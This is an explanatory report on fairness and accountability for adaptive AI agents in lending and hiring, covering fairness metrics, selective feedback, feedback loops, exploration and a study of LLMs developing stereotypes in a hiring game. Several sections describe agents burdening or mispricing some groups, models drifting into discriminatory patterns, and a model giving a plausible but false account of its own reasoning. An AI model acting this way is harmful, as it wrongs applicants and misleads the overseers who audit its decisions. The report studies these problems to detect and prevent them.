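# Fairness and accountability for adaptive AI agents in high-stakes decisions

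## What are adaptive AI agents, and what do fairness and accountability mean for them?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through several actions, using tools such as databases, email or payment systems, without a person approving each step. An adaptive agent also changes its behaviour after deployment. Organisations are introducing agents in fields such as lending, recruitment and clinical care, where a wrong decision can leave somebody without a home or a job. Most of the tests and legal duties for such decisions were designed for static models, which map each case to one output and do not change between updates. Someone who checks a static model for bias in March knows how it will treat the same applicants in October, unless the model has been updated. The results of the same check on an adaptive agent go out of date as the agent changes, possibly without anyone noticing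 when.

Definitions of an agent vary, and the OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* maps their recurring features. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists five features: an agent breaks a goal into sub-tasks, calls external tools, carries out intermediate steps without approval for each, changes something in the outside world (by sending an email or making a payment, for example) and adjusts its plan based on the results. The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents, but Nannini and colleagues argue that its definition of an AI system covers them.

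*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes goal autonomy, the choice of what to pursue, from solution autonomy, the choice of how to pursue it. The human user keeps the first and hands the second to the agent. Solution autonomy matters more for fairness, because a bank can set a lawful goal and its agent can still treat people unfairly through means that nobody at the bank chose.

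### A loan agent and a credit score

A hypothetical bank uses an AI agent to handle personal loans. A self-employed plumber applies for £12,000. The agent pulls six months of bank statements, finds that the plumber's income varies from month to month, and asks for two years of tax returns. The plumber sends one year and says an accountant has the other. The agent accepts this but offers the loan at 11% over three years, where a salaried applicant might have got 9% over five. Over the following years, the agent receives its borrowers' repayment records and uses them in later decisions.

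A static credit-scoring model takes the same fields for every applicant, such as income, existing debts and missed payments, and returns a number. A loan officer or a fixed rule then uses that number to approve or deny the loan. Two applicants with identical entries get identical scores until the bank installs a new version of the model. The loan agent, by contrast, can ask one applicant for more paperwork than another, and it sets the loan's price as well as deciding whether to approve it.

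How much the loan agent differs from the credit score depends on the authority the bank gives it. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, use two five-level scales. Autonomy runs from a person commanding every sub-task to a person who only monitors and can step in. Agency, meaning what the system can perceive and affect, runs from reasoning over supplied text to taking actions that are hard to undo, such as payments. The credit score would sit at the bottom of the agency scale. If the loan agent prepares an offer that stays pending until an officer signs, it sits at the fourth level of both scales. If it issues the offer and releases the money by itself, it sits at the fifth level of both, a combination Safin and Balta regard as the hardest to deploy.

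Safin and Balta treat the two scales as linked, since a person who approves fewer actions also catches fewer errors. They also point out that who authorised an action does not affect whether it can be undone. For example, a payment is no easier to recover because an officer approved it.

### Four ways an agent can change

Adaptation is any change in an agent's behaviour after deployment. It can come from feedback within a task, memory across cases, retraining, or replacement of the underlying model. These differ technically in whether they change the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds to an input.

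Feedback within a task does not change the model's weights, and its effect ends when the case closes. The plumber's statements became part of the model's input, and the model then requested tax returns, which it would not have done for someone on a steady salary.

Memory lasts longer. Suppose the agent stores a note that applicants who send only one year of tax returns often drop out later, and retrieves it whenever a self-employed person applies. From then on, it asks those applicants for more documents at the outset. It treats them differently because the text going into the model has changed, even though the weights have not. Nannini and colleagues count both memory and feedback as "adaptiveness" in the sense of the EU AI Act.

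Retraining alters the model's weights. The bank or its supplier adjusts the model so that its predictions better fit the accumulated repayment records. An agent may contain more than one model. If the loan agent calls a separate credit model as a tool, the bank can change the agent's decisions by retraining the credit model, without changing the language model that runs the conversation.

Finally, a vendor can replace the underlying model without any decision by the bank. The bank's instructions, tools and stored notes stay in place, but a model with different weights now uses them. Many firms are exposed to this. The *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Garvey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 63% of surveyed financial firms run internal workflows on external foundation models, which are large general-purpose models trained by another company.

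A bank that tracks only the version numbers of its models can detect retraining and replacement, if the vendor announces them, but it will miss what the agent has learned through memory. When any of these changes add up to behaviour that nobody planned or tested, the result is called drift. A thousand stored notes that no employee has read are a likely source of drift, while a scheduled retraining with a fairness test before release is adaptation without drift.

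### Three measures of fairness

Judging whether an agent has drifted into unfairness requires a measure of fairness, and the common measures give conflicting results. In an invented example, 1,000 people from each of two groups apply to the bank, and the agent sorts the applicants into two bands. It estimates that those in the upper band each have a 90% chance of repaying and approves them. It estimates that those in the lower band each have a 30% chance and refuses them.

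| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay a loan | 600 | 486 |
| Approved | 500 (50%) | 310 (31%) |
| Would repay, but refused | 150 of 600 (25%) | 207 of 486 (43%) |
| Would default, but approved | 50 of 400 (12.5%) | 31 of 514 (6%) |
| Repay, among the approved | 450 of 500 (90%) | 279 of 310 (90%) |
| Would repay, among the refused | 150 of 500 (30%) | 207 of 690 (30%) |

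Demographic parity requires equal rates of favourable decisions across groups. The agent fails this test because it approves 50% of applicants in one group and 31% in the other. Equal error rates require that the agent wrongly refuse the same share of good borrowers in each group and wrongly approve the same share of bad ones. The agent fails this test too, because applicants from group B who would have repaid are far more likely to be refused. Calibration requires that a stated probability be equally accurate in each group, and here the agent does well, since its 90% and 30% estimates are accurate for both groups. The bank could correctly cite the bottom two rows to defend its agent, and a rejected applicant from group B could correctly cite the three rows above them to criticise it.

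The conflict comes from the difference in base rates, the share of each group that would repay (60% and 48.6%). If *b* is the base rate, *T* the share of good borrowers the agent approves and *F* the share of bad borrowers it approves, then the approval rate is *Tb* + *F*(1 − *b*), and the share of approved borrowers who repay is *Tb* divided by that sum. When *T* and *F* are the same in both groups, with *T* larger than *F* and *F* above zero, both quantities rise with *b*. The group with the higher base rate then has a higher approval rate, which violates demographic parity, and a higher repayment rate among its approved borrowers, so a stated 90% cannot be true of both groups.

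The bank also cannot impose parity and still satisfy the other fairness measures. To approve 500 people in group B, it would have to take 190 from the lower band, of whom 57 would repay and 133 would default. Repayment among approved borrowers in group B would fall from 90% to 67%, and the bank would approve 32% of that group's bad borrowers, against 12.5% in group A. Those 133 people would also end up with debts they cannot pay, so parity would harm some of the people it is meant to help. Which measure to relax is a moral and legal question that cannot be settled by arithmetic.

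A real bank could not fill in the whole table, because it would not know how many of the refused applicants would have repaid. An agent also partly determines the base rate through the loan terms it sets, because a borrower who would repay at 9% interest over five years may default at 11% over three.

### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

In discrimination law, a practice has a disparate impact if it appears neutral but disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, even if nobody intended it to. For example, a request for two years of tax returns mentions no protected group, but it may mainly affect one group if that group contains many more self-employed people.

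US employment regulators use the four-fifths rule as a first screen. This rule of thumb flags a group's selection rate if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. With approval rates of 50% and 31%, the ratio is 0.31 / 0.50 = 0.62, which is below 0.8. A low ratio is a reason to investigate, but it does not settle the matter, because the practice may be justified.

Chance can also produce a low ratio. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) therefore count a disparity as adverse impact, the term in US employment guidance, only if it is also statistically significant. They divide the difference between the two selection rates by its standard error and require a result of at least 1.96. For the bank's 2,000 applicants, the result is about 8.7. If the bank had approved 10 of 20 people in one group and 6 of 20 in the other, the ratio would be slightly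 lower, at 0.60, but the result would be only 1.3.

Bommasani and colleagues applied this standard to 4.2 million job applications that passed through software from one vendor, pymetrics, between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played online games, and a model for each position turned the results into "recommend" or "do not recommend". Across all positions, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is too high to indicate adverse impact. But the US guidelines assess each position separately. By that measure, about one position in ten had adverse impact against Black applicants, and 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants went to such positions. Among applications from Asian applicants, 14.74% went to positions with adverse impact against Asian applicants.

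Averages can hide this because high recommendation rates in one kind of job offset low rates in another. *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), Stanford HAI's summary of the study, adds that equal recommendation rates would have sent 40,000 more applications from Black and Asian candidates to the next stage. The evidence is incomplete because only 40% of applicants reported their race. The result is still striking, since pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model it builds.

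The pymetrics models were static, so each one always gave the same answer to the same gameplay data. This let the researchers work out what result every applicant would have received from every model, including models for jobs the person never applied for. They could do the same for the loan agent a year later only if the bank had kept a copy of the agent's memory and models for each day the agent made decisions.

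### Accountability

Fairness measures show whether something has gone wrong. Accountability is an identifiable party's duty to the person affected to explain what went wrong, correct it and compensate them. If the loan agent overcharged the plumber because of a bad note in its memory, the bank would have to explain what led to the 11%, reprice the loan, delete the note so that it doesn't affect the next applicant, and refund the excess interest.

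Each part is harder with an adaptive agent. An explanation has to describe the agent as it was on the day of the decision, and the agent itself is a poor source for one. Reed and colleagues warn that a language model's account of its own reasoning can be plausible but false. Correcting a single loan decision doesn't remove the cause of the error if that cause is in the agent's memory or retrained weights.

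People also disagree about who the identifiable party should be. Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, argue that regulation assumes a firm can foresee, control and explain what its systems do. They argue that agents make this assumption less reliable, leaving what some lawyers call an accountability gap. When Garvey and colleagues asked who should bear responsibility, 38% of regulators put it primarily on the regulated financial institution, compared with 18% of industry respondents.

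### How far lenders and employers use agents

In the FCA's *The Mills Review*, written for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, the reviewer describes firms moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them. In lending the move is real but has not gone far. The best figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey with the FCA. As DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports, 105 firms answered the detailed questions, and 80% of them had deployed agents. The uses were mostly modest:

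- 80% used agents to support decisions by people.
- 46% had agents that carry out actions within predefined rules.
- 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions.
- 2% had agents with broad autonomy.

No more than 9% expected to let agents execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers by the end of the coming year. The bank in the running example, whose agent issues its own offers, would be in a small minority.

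Other counts look much higher. CIO Dive cites a June report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, which found that 62% of financial firms have deployed agents and that 93% of those firms give them autonomy. The two surveys probably measure different things. The British regulators' 2% excludes agents that act within fixed rules, although such agents have some autonomy.

Garvey and colleagues found that 52% of financial firms worldwide were adopting agents, with more than half of those still at the pilot stage. About 54% of firms use AI to model credit risk, but that figure covers all kinds of AI, including ordinary scoring models. About two-thirds of firms do not monitor their AI for bias.

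Reports from American banks show the same mixture. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) describes tools that score business borrowers and draft loan memos, often at banks that have not updated their own rules. Scoring and drafting alone do not make a tool an agent. PYMNTS's *First Internet Bank Bets AI Means More Loans, Not Fewer People* (2026) reports that First Internet Bank of Indiana does use agents. They run compliance checks on applications for government-backed small-business loans, and have cut eight to ten hours of work to under one. These checks are a step in preparing a loan and do not set its terms.

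In hiring, ordinary screening software is common, but there is little evidence on agents. Bommasani and colleagues cite a figure that over 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants. *The State of AI in HR 2026* (2026), from SHRM, the American association of human resources professionals, reports that 46% of organisations expect to use AI in HR this year. Recruiterflow's *The State of AI in Recruiting 2026* (2026), a vendor's article, cites a SHRM figure of 27% for recruiting specifically. Much of the gap between 27% and 90% may depend on whether employers think of a ranking filter as AI.

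Evidence on the use of agents themselves consists mainly of stated plans. MarketingProfs reports a Korn Ferry consultancy survey in which 52% of 1,600 talent leaders planned to add autonomous agents to their teams in 2026. How much work these agents would do might vary widely. The recruitment agents that Nannini and colleagues describe screen CVs, rank candidates, book interviews and draft rejection emails, but an employer could buy one only to book interviews.

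## How does acting in sequence make fairness harder?

Demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration each describe one batch of decisions. A loan agent decides many batches in sequence, and each batch changes both the next pool of applicants and the records the agent learns from. The agent can therefore start failing a fairness test it once passed, even if nobody has changed its rules.

### States, actions and outcomes

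Researchers usually model such a sequence as a Markov decision process, which has a state, an action, an outcome and a next state. For the loan agent, the state is what it knows about an applicant, such as income and credit score. The action is its decision, and the outcome is repayment or default. The next state is the applicant's situation when they apply again, which depends on what happened the first time because repaying a loan raises a credit score and defaulting lowers it.

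*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) adds a fairness condition to this model. The difference between two groups' average benefit must stay within a small tolerance at every step, not just at the single step that a test on one batch of decisions checks.

A lender that satisfies demographic parity in one round can fail it in the next, even if its cut-offs stay the same. Suppose the invented bank, with 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, imposes demographic parity and approves 500 people from each group, of whom 450 repay in group A and 336 in group B. Everyone then applies again under the same cut-offs. The people the bank refused still score below them, and so do the borrowers who defaulted, because defaulting lowered their scores. The bank now approves 450 people from group A and 336 from group B. The ratio of the approval rates falls from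 1 to 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule.

In this example the borrowers changed while the bank's rule stayed the same. The bank also learns over time, and it learns faster about some groups than about others.

### Selective feedback

A bank finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. This selective feedback can make an early mistake permanent. Suppose the bank loses money on anyone with less than a 70% chance of repaying, and that 80% of recent immigrants would repay. The bank has lent to only ten of them so far, and by bad luck four defaulted. Its estimate for the group is therefore 60%, so its AI agent refuses every recent immigrant who applies after that. No new repayment records arrive, and the estimate stays at 60% for as long as the bank relies on its own data. Four or more defaults would occur in about 12% of such samples of ten.

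An overestimate of a group's repayment rate tends to correct itself. If ten out of ten borrowers repay in a group where the true rate is 60%, the agent keeps lending, defaults accumulate and the estimate falls. But an underestimate that stops the agent lending to a group also stops it from collecting the data that would correct the error. Groups with short records are most at risk of such an error, because small samples are more often far from the true rate. With 1,000 past loans, the bank would almost never mistake an 80% repayment rate for 60%.

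Selective feedback also undermines fairness tests. Equality of opportunity, one half of the equal-error-rates measure, requires that good borrowers have the same chance of approval in every group. An auditor who uses only people with known outcomes counts only people the bank approved, so the approval rate for good borrowers comes out at 100% in every group, however many the bank turned away. Valdrighi and colleagues prove more generally that, for all three measures they study, equality among accepted applicants does not guarantee equality among all applicants.

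One remedy is to train a second model to guess how refused applicants would have behaved, and to fill in the missing outcomes with its guesses. The guesses bring in a bias of their own. For the gap between two groups' repayment rates, the paper shows that

measured gap = true gap + (*r*₁*e*₁ − *r*₀*e*₀)

where *r* is the share of a group that the bank refuses and *e* is the average error of the guesses about those people. Without the parity rule, the invented bank refuses 69% of group B and 50% of group A. If the guesses are 10 percentage points too pessimistic about both groups, the bracket is −0.069 + 0.050, and group B appears to be 1.9 points further behind than it is. The same error does more damage to the group with more refusals.

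The true gap stays within a chosen tolerance if the measured gap and the bracket are each no more than half that tolerance. But the bank can estimate *e* only from people it accepted at some point, and it may have accepted hardly anyone who resembles the people it now refuses. Valdrighi and colleagues therefore propose a learning algorithm that encourages the bank to try lending to such applicants. In partly simulated tests, the algorithm came close to the fairness and performance of a system with access to every true outcome.

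### Feedback loops in policing and lending

Besides preserving errors, selective feedback can magnify a small difference between groups until it dominates every decision. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues proved this in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) for software that sends police officers to the places with the most recorded crime.

One model of predictive policing software is an urn of coloured balls. Each colour stands for a district, and the mix of colours stands for the software's estimate of where crime happens. Each day, the police draw a ball, put it back and send an officer to the district of that colour. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. Nobody records crime in a district that has no officer that day.

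Suppose an officer finds crime on 10% of visits to district A and 11% of visits to district B. A sensible split would send officers to B about 52% of the time. If *s* is the current share of B balls, the chance that the next ball added is a B ball is 0.11*s* / (0.10(1 − *s*) + 0.11*s*). This is larger than *s* whenever both colours are present, so the share of B balls tends to rise. Ensign and colleagues show that in the long run the software sends every officer to district B. If the two districts have the same crime rate, the split settles at a random level that depends on the balls in the urn at the start, and further visits don't bring it to an even split.

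They then filled the urn with drug-crime records from Oakland, California. The district with the most records had 609 and a randomly chosen one had 7. Estimates of actual drug use based on public health data were far closer together, at 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day, which would justify sending 61% of officers to the first district. The simulated urn ended up sending 100% there. Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the error but did not remove it, even under the generous assumption that residents report crime at its true rate.

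The proposed fix is to discard some of the data. If officers spend 90% of their days in one district, the police discard 90% of the incidents they find there and only 10% of those from the other district. The records then reflect crime rates instead of patrol rates. When Ensign and colleagues filtered the data this way before feeding it to a simulation of PredPol, a widely used policing product, its predictions stayed close to the correct split.

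The paper's comparison of this feedback to hiring and lending is loose. The urn counts incidents, so a district looks worse simply because officers visit it more often. An ordinary credit model avoids that error because it estimates the share of borrowers who repay. An agent with a memory is closer to the urn. If the loan agent looks up similar past successes before it decides, it will find more of them for the groups it has lent to most. Its notes can also be self-fulfilling, since the extra paperwork it demands because of its note about drop-outs may make more self-employed applicants drop out. Researchers have seen language models form stereotypes from experience in a simulated hiring game. The EU AI Act has a clause on feedback loops in systems that keep learning.

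Discarding or reweighting records can correct for uneven data collection only if there are some records from every group. Police who visit a district on 10% of days can correct for the imbalance, but a bank that lends to no recent immigrants has no repayment records from them to reweight.

### When approval does harm

If refusals leave the bank with too little data, a natural response is to approve more people from the disadvantaged group. Whether this helps them depends on how a loan affects the borrower. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) analyzes this question for a lender that must treat two groups equally.

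In their simulations, a repaid loan adds 75 points to the borrower's credit score and a default subtracts 150. If *p* is the chance of repayment, the expected change in the score is 75*p* − 150(1 − *p*), or 225*p* − 150, which is zero when *p* is two thirds. Below that, a loan lowers the borrower's expected score. Someone with an even chance of repaying loses 37.5 points on average.

A bank that cares only about profit avoids such borrowers. Suppose it earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default. Its expected profit is then *p* − 4(1 − *p*), or 5*p* − 4, which is positive only if *p* is above 80%. Everyone the bank approves therefore has a better than two-thirds chance of repaying and can expect a higher score. Liu and colleagues prove that profit-seeking never lowers a group's average score as long as the bank needs a higher chance of repayment to break even than the borrower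 does.

If the bank must approve both groups at the same rate, it chooses the rate that brings in the most total profit. It approves more people in the lower-scoring group until the loss on the last borrower there equals the profit on the last borrower in the other group, with each weighted by group size. The simulations used a population that was 82% white and 18% Black. If the last white borrower approved has an 83% chance of repaying, the bank earns an average of 0.15 on that loan. It can accept an average loss of 0.15 × 82/18, or about 0.68, on the last Black borrower. That borrower would have a 66% chance of repaying, slightly below the level needed to avoid harm. The smaller the minority, the lower the scores the bank will accept from it, because bad loans to a small group cost little in total.

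For the group's average score to fall, these borrowers' losses must outweigh the gains of those with better prospects. Liu and colleagues tested whether this happens in simulations based on a sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times the profit on a repaid loan, requiring equal approval rates lowered the Black group's average score. When a default cost ten times that profit, the bank was cautious enough that no fairness rule lowered it. Equality of opportunity caused no decline in either simulation, although the paper proves that it can under other conditions.

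The invented bank shows a milder form of the problem. Without a parity rule, its 310 loans to group B raise the average score of the group's 1,000 applicants by 16.3 points. The 190 extra loans needed for parity lower those borrowers' scores by an average of 82.5 points, which reduces the rise in the group's average to 0.6 points. Group A's average rises by 26.3 points with or without the rule. The gap between the groups therefore grows by about 26 points with the rule, compared with about 10 without it.

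These results depend heavily on the assumed numbers. In general, a loan does harm when the chance of repayment is below the loss from default divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from repayment (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, 2026). If repayment raised a score by 150 points instead of 75, this threshold would fall from two thirds to one half.

How a model treats refusals also matters. In the 2018 model, a refusal leaves the applicant's score unchanged. The main simulations in the 2026 paper subtract 50 points for a refusal, so a loan is better than a refusal for anyone with more than about a 44% chance of repaying. Fifty points is probably too much for a credit score, since Liu and colleagues note that a rejected application affects it little compared with a default. The penalty may be more realistic if the score represents someone's whole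 financial position, because a plumber who is refused a loan to replace a broken van loses income.

Valdrighi and colleagues also show that fairness need not cost the lender money. A loan to an applicant just below the bank's break-even point loses almost nothing on average in the first round. If the applicant repays, they return as a more profitable customer, and if they default, the bank can refuse them next time. The bank therefore earns more over two rounds by lending slightly more generously than would be best for a single round. Their simulation used 500,000 applicants, with the usual gain of 75 for a repaid loan and loss of 150 for a default. Lowering the cut-off for Black applicants from a score of about 655 to about 580, while leaving the cut-off for white applicants unchanged, was better for both the lender and the worse-off group than ignoring fairness.

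The benefit depended on how the policy narrowed the gap. A policy that did so partly by refusing more white applicants cost the lender more than it gained. Separate cut-offs by race may be illegal in lending, according to the paper.

A bank that judges its lending agent by accuracy can miss harm the agent causes. In one simulation, credit scores fell only after a default and never rose. Lending more to Black applicants reduced their chances of repaying later loans, yet the lender's accuracy improved because people whose finances had been ruined were easier to refuse correctly.

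Both papers follow borrowers through only one round of change, so neither shows what happens after years of lending. Other work suggests that short-term and long-term fairness can conflict, but that the conflict is avoidable. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) describes an earlier finding that forbidding any direct use of a protected attribute, a common rule for single decisions, can hinder long-term fairness. It also identifies another short-term requirement that need not have this effect. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) cites models in which affirmative action brings losses at first but improves outcomes later.

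The case against equal approval rates is also weakest where selective feedback has most distorted the bank's estimates. Liu and colleagues find that fairness rules are more likely to help when the bank underestimates a group's ability to repay. The recent immigrants with an 80% repayment rate would benefit from loans that the bank would refuse based on its records. The bank cannot distinguish them from a group that actually repays only 60% of the time without making some loans and seeing whether they are repaid.

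### Learning by exploring

Exploration means choosing an option with an uncertain result in order to learn about it. A common method, the upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule, adds a bonus to each option's estimated value and ranks the options by the total, which represents the highest value each could plausibly have. The bonus is large when there are few records of an option and shrinks as records accumulate. An ordinary predictive model would rank the options by estimated value alone.

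A simple version adds a bonus of 1/√*n* to a group's repayment rate, where *n* is the number of past loans to that group. For the recent immigrants, with six repayments out of ten, this gives 0.60 + 0.32 = 0.92, which is above the bank's cut-off of 0.70, so the agent keeps lending. If 80% of the group repay, the observed rate rises towards 0.80 as the bonus shrinks, and lending continues. If only half repay, the total drops below 0.70 after roughly 25 loans and lending stops. In standard versions, the bonus also grows slowly with the total number of decisions, so the agent occasionally returns to options it had abandoned.

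*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) tested this approach on 88,666 applications for jobs in areas such as consulting and data science at a large American company, covering January 2016 to April 2019. The company's recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their CVs, and about one in ten interviews led to a hire. The researchers built two models to choose whom to interview. A supervised model picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired, and a UCB model added a bonus for uncertainty. Both received new hiring results over time.

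| | Human recruiters | Supervised model | UCB model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of applicants selected for interview | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Share of selected applicants who would be hired | 10% | 32% | 27% |

Both models chose applicants who were far more likely to be hired than those the recruiters chose. The supervised model also more than halved the share of Black and Hispanic candidates, who made up 13% of applicants. It kept updating on new results, but nothing in its design favored people unlike those the company had hired before. The UCB model selected nearly six times as large a share of Black and Hispanic candidates as the supervised model, with a hiring rate five percentage points lower. It had no diversity target, and a version without data on race, ethnicity or gender still chose more Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did.

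The diversity figures are more certain than the hiring figures. Li and colleagues knew the demographics of every applicant, but they worked from old records and could not see how applicants the company never interviewed would have done. They estimated this from similar applicants it did interview, which assumes that recruiters had no important information missing from the data. This is plausible because recruiters never met the applicants at that stage. The researchers also used the random assignment of applicants to strict and lenient screeners, and again found that following the UCB model's advice in borderline cases would improve both hiring rates and diversity.

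The study did not fully test exploration because the models could learn only from people the company had interviewed. It also measured candidates' quality mainly by whether the company hired them, and any prejudice among the interviewers would affect that measure. Performance ratings agreed with the main results, but they are weak evidence because they covered only a small number of hires.

### Who pays for the experiment?

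In the hiring study, a failed experiment takes some of the company's staff time and puts the candidate through an interview that doesn't lead to a job. Failed experiments in lending do more harm. If the bank makes 25 loans to a group before it discovers that only half its members repay, about a dozen people default and lose 150 points each. The bank loses money too, but it can use what it has learned to make better loans to others, which doesn't help the borrowers who defaulted.

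The stakes can be even higher in bail decisions, where Valdrighi and colleagues mention the ethical problem of learning by exploration, since a coin flip might decide whether someone goes to jail. Refusing to experiment also harms people, but that harm is harder to see. Creditworthy immigrants who never get a loan suffer from the bank's ignorance, and its records don't show that they would have repaid. A bank could make experimenting less harmful by offering smaller loans, though someone who repays £500 may not be able to repay £12,000.

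Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Learning*, examined how fairly a lender can run such experiments. In the simplest version of their model, the lender chooses among *k* groups of applicants in each round, without knowing how well each group repays. They call the lender fair if, with high probability, it never gives a group that repays less well a higher chance of being chosen in any round than one that repays better. This standard is hard to meet while the lender is still learning the repayment rates, because it is only once the lender knows them that choosing the best group is both fair and what it would want to do anyway.

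To be safe, a fair lender has to give two groups equal chances for as long as its margins of error for them overlap. If the margins for groups 1 and 2 overlap, and so do those for groups 2 and 3, all three groups must have equal chances, even if group 1 is clearly better than group 3. So the lender may have to choose among them by lottery for a long time.

Joseph and colleagues prove that in the worst case this takes on the order of *k*³ rounds, compared with *k* for the ordinary UCB rule. Their proof uses groups whose repayment rates differ by about 1/*k*. Telling two such groups apart takes around *k*² observations of each, and a lottery gives each group only one round in *k*, so the total is around *k*³ rounds. Ignoring constants, ten groups would need about 1,000 rounds instead of 10. When the lender must also learn how an applicant's details predict repayment, the number of rounds is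 manageable if the relationship is linear, but it can grow exponentially with the number of details if repayment depends on meeting several yes-or-no conditions at once.

By this standard the UCB rule is unfair, because its bonus can put a worse applicant ahead of a better one. The model that raised the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees in the hiring study would also fail, as does an ordinary predictive model when it favours groups merely because they have longer records. The fair alternative is the lottery, which spreads the risks of the experiment evenly, but the lender learns more slowly and must again face the discomfort of deciding someone's future by chance. Exploration is easiest to justify where a failure does the applicant little harm, as in an interview, and hardest where the applicant's chance of repaying may be so low that a loan would harm them.

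### Unequal treatment before the decision

In the lending models of Liu and colleagues and Valdrighi and colleagues, the only choice is whether to approve or refuse a loan. Before deciding, a loan agent also asks questions, requests documents, searches for records and chooses when to stop. It can treat people unequally in any of these steps, even if its approval rates match across groups.

Suppose the agent asks 20% of group A and 60% of group B for two years of tax returns, and a quarter of the people it asks give up. Out of 1,000 applicants in each group, 950 in group A and 850 in group B complete their applications. If the agent approves half of the completed applications in each group, a report based on completed applications shows equal approval rates. As a share of all applicants, the approval rates are 47.5% and 42.5%, a ratio of 0.89, which would still pass the four-fifths rule. Neither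 comparison includes the hours that people in group B spent finding documents or the fees they paid to accountants.

Unequal effort can also distort the decision itself. If the agent reads two years of bank statements for some applicants and two months for others, it will have trouble telling good borrowers from bad ones in the second group, so the good ones will look average. If that average is below the cut-off, the agent refuses everyone in the group, and because of selective feedback it never learns which of them would have repaid.

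This kind of inequality occurs in human recruiting. Li and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Bartos and others in Eastern Europe, in which hiring managers paid less attention to CVs with Roma-sounding names. They also cite a finding that recruiters for software engineering jobs spent a median of 31 seconds on each CV. An agent is not short of time in this way, but it may have a limited number of searches and model calls to divide among applicants. Published measurements of how AI agents do this are hard to find, so the size of the problem is unknown.

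Someone with a thin or irregular record may need to provide more evidence to get an equally accurate decision, so asking everyone the same number of questions would be a poor standard. The plumber's tax returns, for example, gave the agent a reason to approve a loan that a fixed score might have ruled out. A better test would compare applicants in similar financial positions and record what the agent asked of each, how long each one waited and how many gave up. It would also check whether the extra documents ever changed the result. If the agent keeps asking one group for tax returns that make no difference to its decisions, it burdens that group for no benefit.

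## Can an agent learn to discriminate from its own experience?

A loan agent may ask one group for more paperwork because its training data contained a prejudice against that group, because people in the group really do have thinner records, or because it drew a false conclusion from a few of its own early cases. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether large language models draw such false conclusions. The models played a hiring game in which every group was equally good at every job, so they had no sound reason to prefer one group to another.

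### The hiring game

The opening prompt gives the model the role of a hiring consultant in Toma City, a fictional town whose residents come from four villages called Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, one job opens and one person from each village applies. The only information about each applicant is their village. The model picks one, is told immediately whether that person was a good fit, and earns a point if so. Its task is to make as many good hires as possible. The model is not told that every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job.

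As the game goes on, the conversation grows longer and the model can read each earlier choice and its result, but its weights never change. This is adaptation through feedback within a task. It would become memory if an agent stored the record and used it in later tasks.

The twenty jobs fall into four types according to how competent and how warm people expect the jobholder to be. Doctors and teachers rank high on both, lawyers and bankers on competence only, childcare aides and waiters on warmth only, and janitors and dishwashers on neither.

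Wu and colleagues use a stratification index to measure how far a player sorts the villages into different types of job. If *p*ⱼ is the share of a village's hires that fall in job type *j*, the entropy of those shares is

*H* = −Σ *p*ⱼ log₂ *p*ⱼ

The entropy of a village's hires is 2 when they split evenly across the four types of job and 0 when they are all in one type. The index is 2 minus the average entropy of the villages, averaged again over 30 games for each model and style of prompt. It therefore runs from 0, for a perfectly even spread, to 2, when each village has only one type of job. Random choice scores about 0.25 because each village gets only about ten hires in a game, and so few hires rarely split evenly four ways.

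| Who chooses | Stratification index | Share of a village's hires in its main job type |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 | 53% |
| People | 0.84 | 76% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning before it answers | 0.89 | 78% |
| Average of the frontier models | 1.39 | 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 | 97% |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 | 98% |

The last column converts each score to a percentage, assuming that a village's other hires split evenly among the remaining three types. The human score comes from 200 people who played the same game online. The frontier models, the most advanced in each family at the time, scored 65% higher on average. Only Qwen's score was close to the human score, and the difference between the two could be due to chance.

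### How one failure becomes a pattern

In one illustration from the paper, the first opening is for a teacher. The model picks the Aima applicant, who turns out to be a bad fit, which happens one time in ten. The next opening is for a garbage collector. The model guesses that Aimas may be better at physical work and picks the Aima applicant again. This hire succeeds, and the model states that it now knows what Aimas are good at. The third opening is for a doctor, and the model picks the Reku applicant.

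Suppose the Reku doctor succeeds, as nine out of ten would. A few rounds later, the town needs a professor. For jobs of this type, the record now shows one failure for Aimas, one success for Rekus and nothing for the other two villages. The model picks another Reku, who probably succeeds too. By the end of the game, about ten jobs of this type have opened. The first went to an Aima and the rest to Rekus. One of the Rekus may have failed, but eight successes out of nine still look better than none out of one. The Aimas' record cannot improve because the model never picks another Aima for these jobs.

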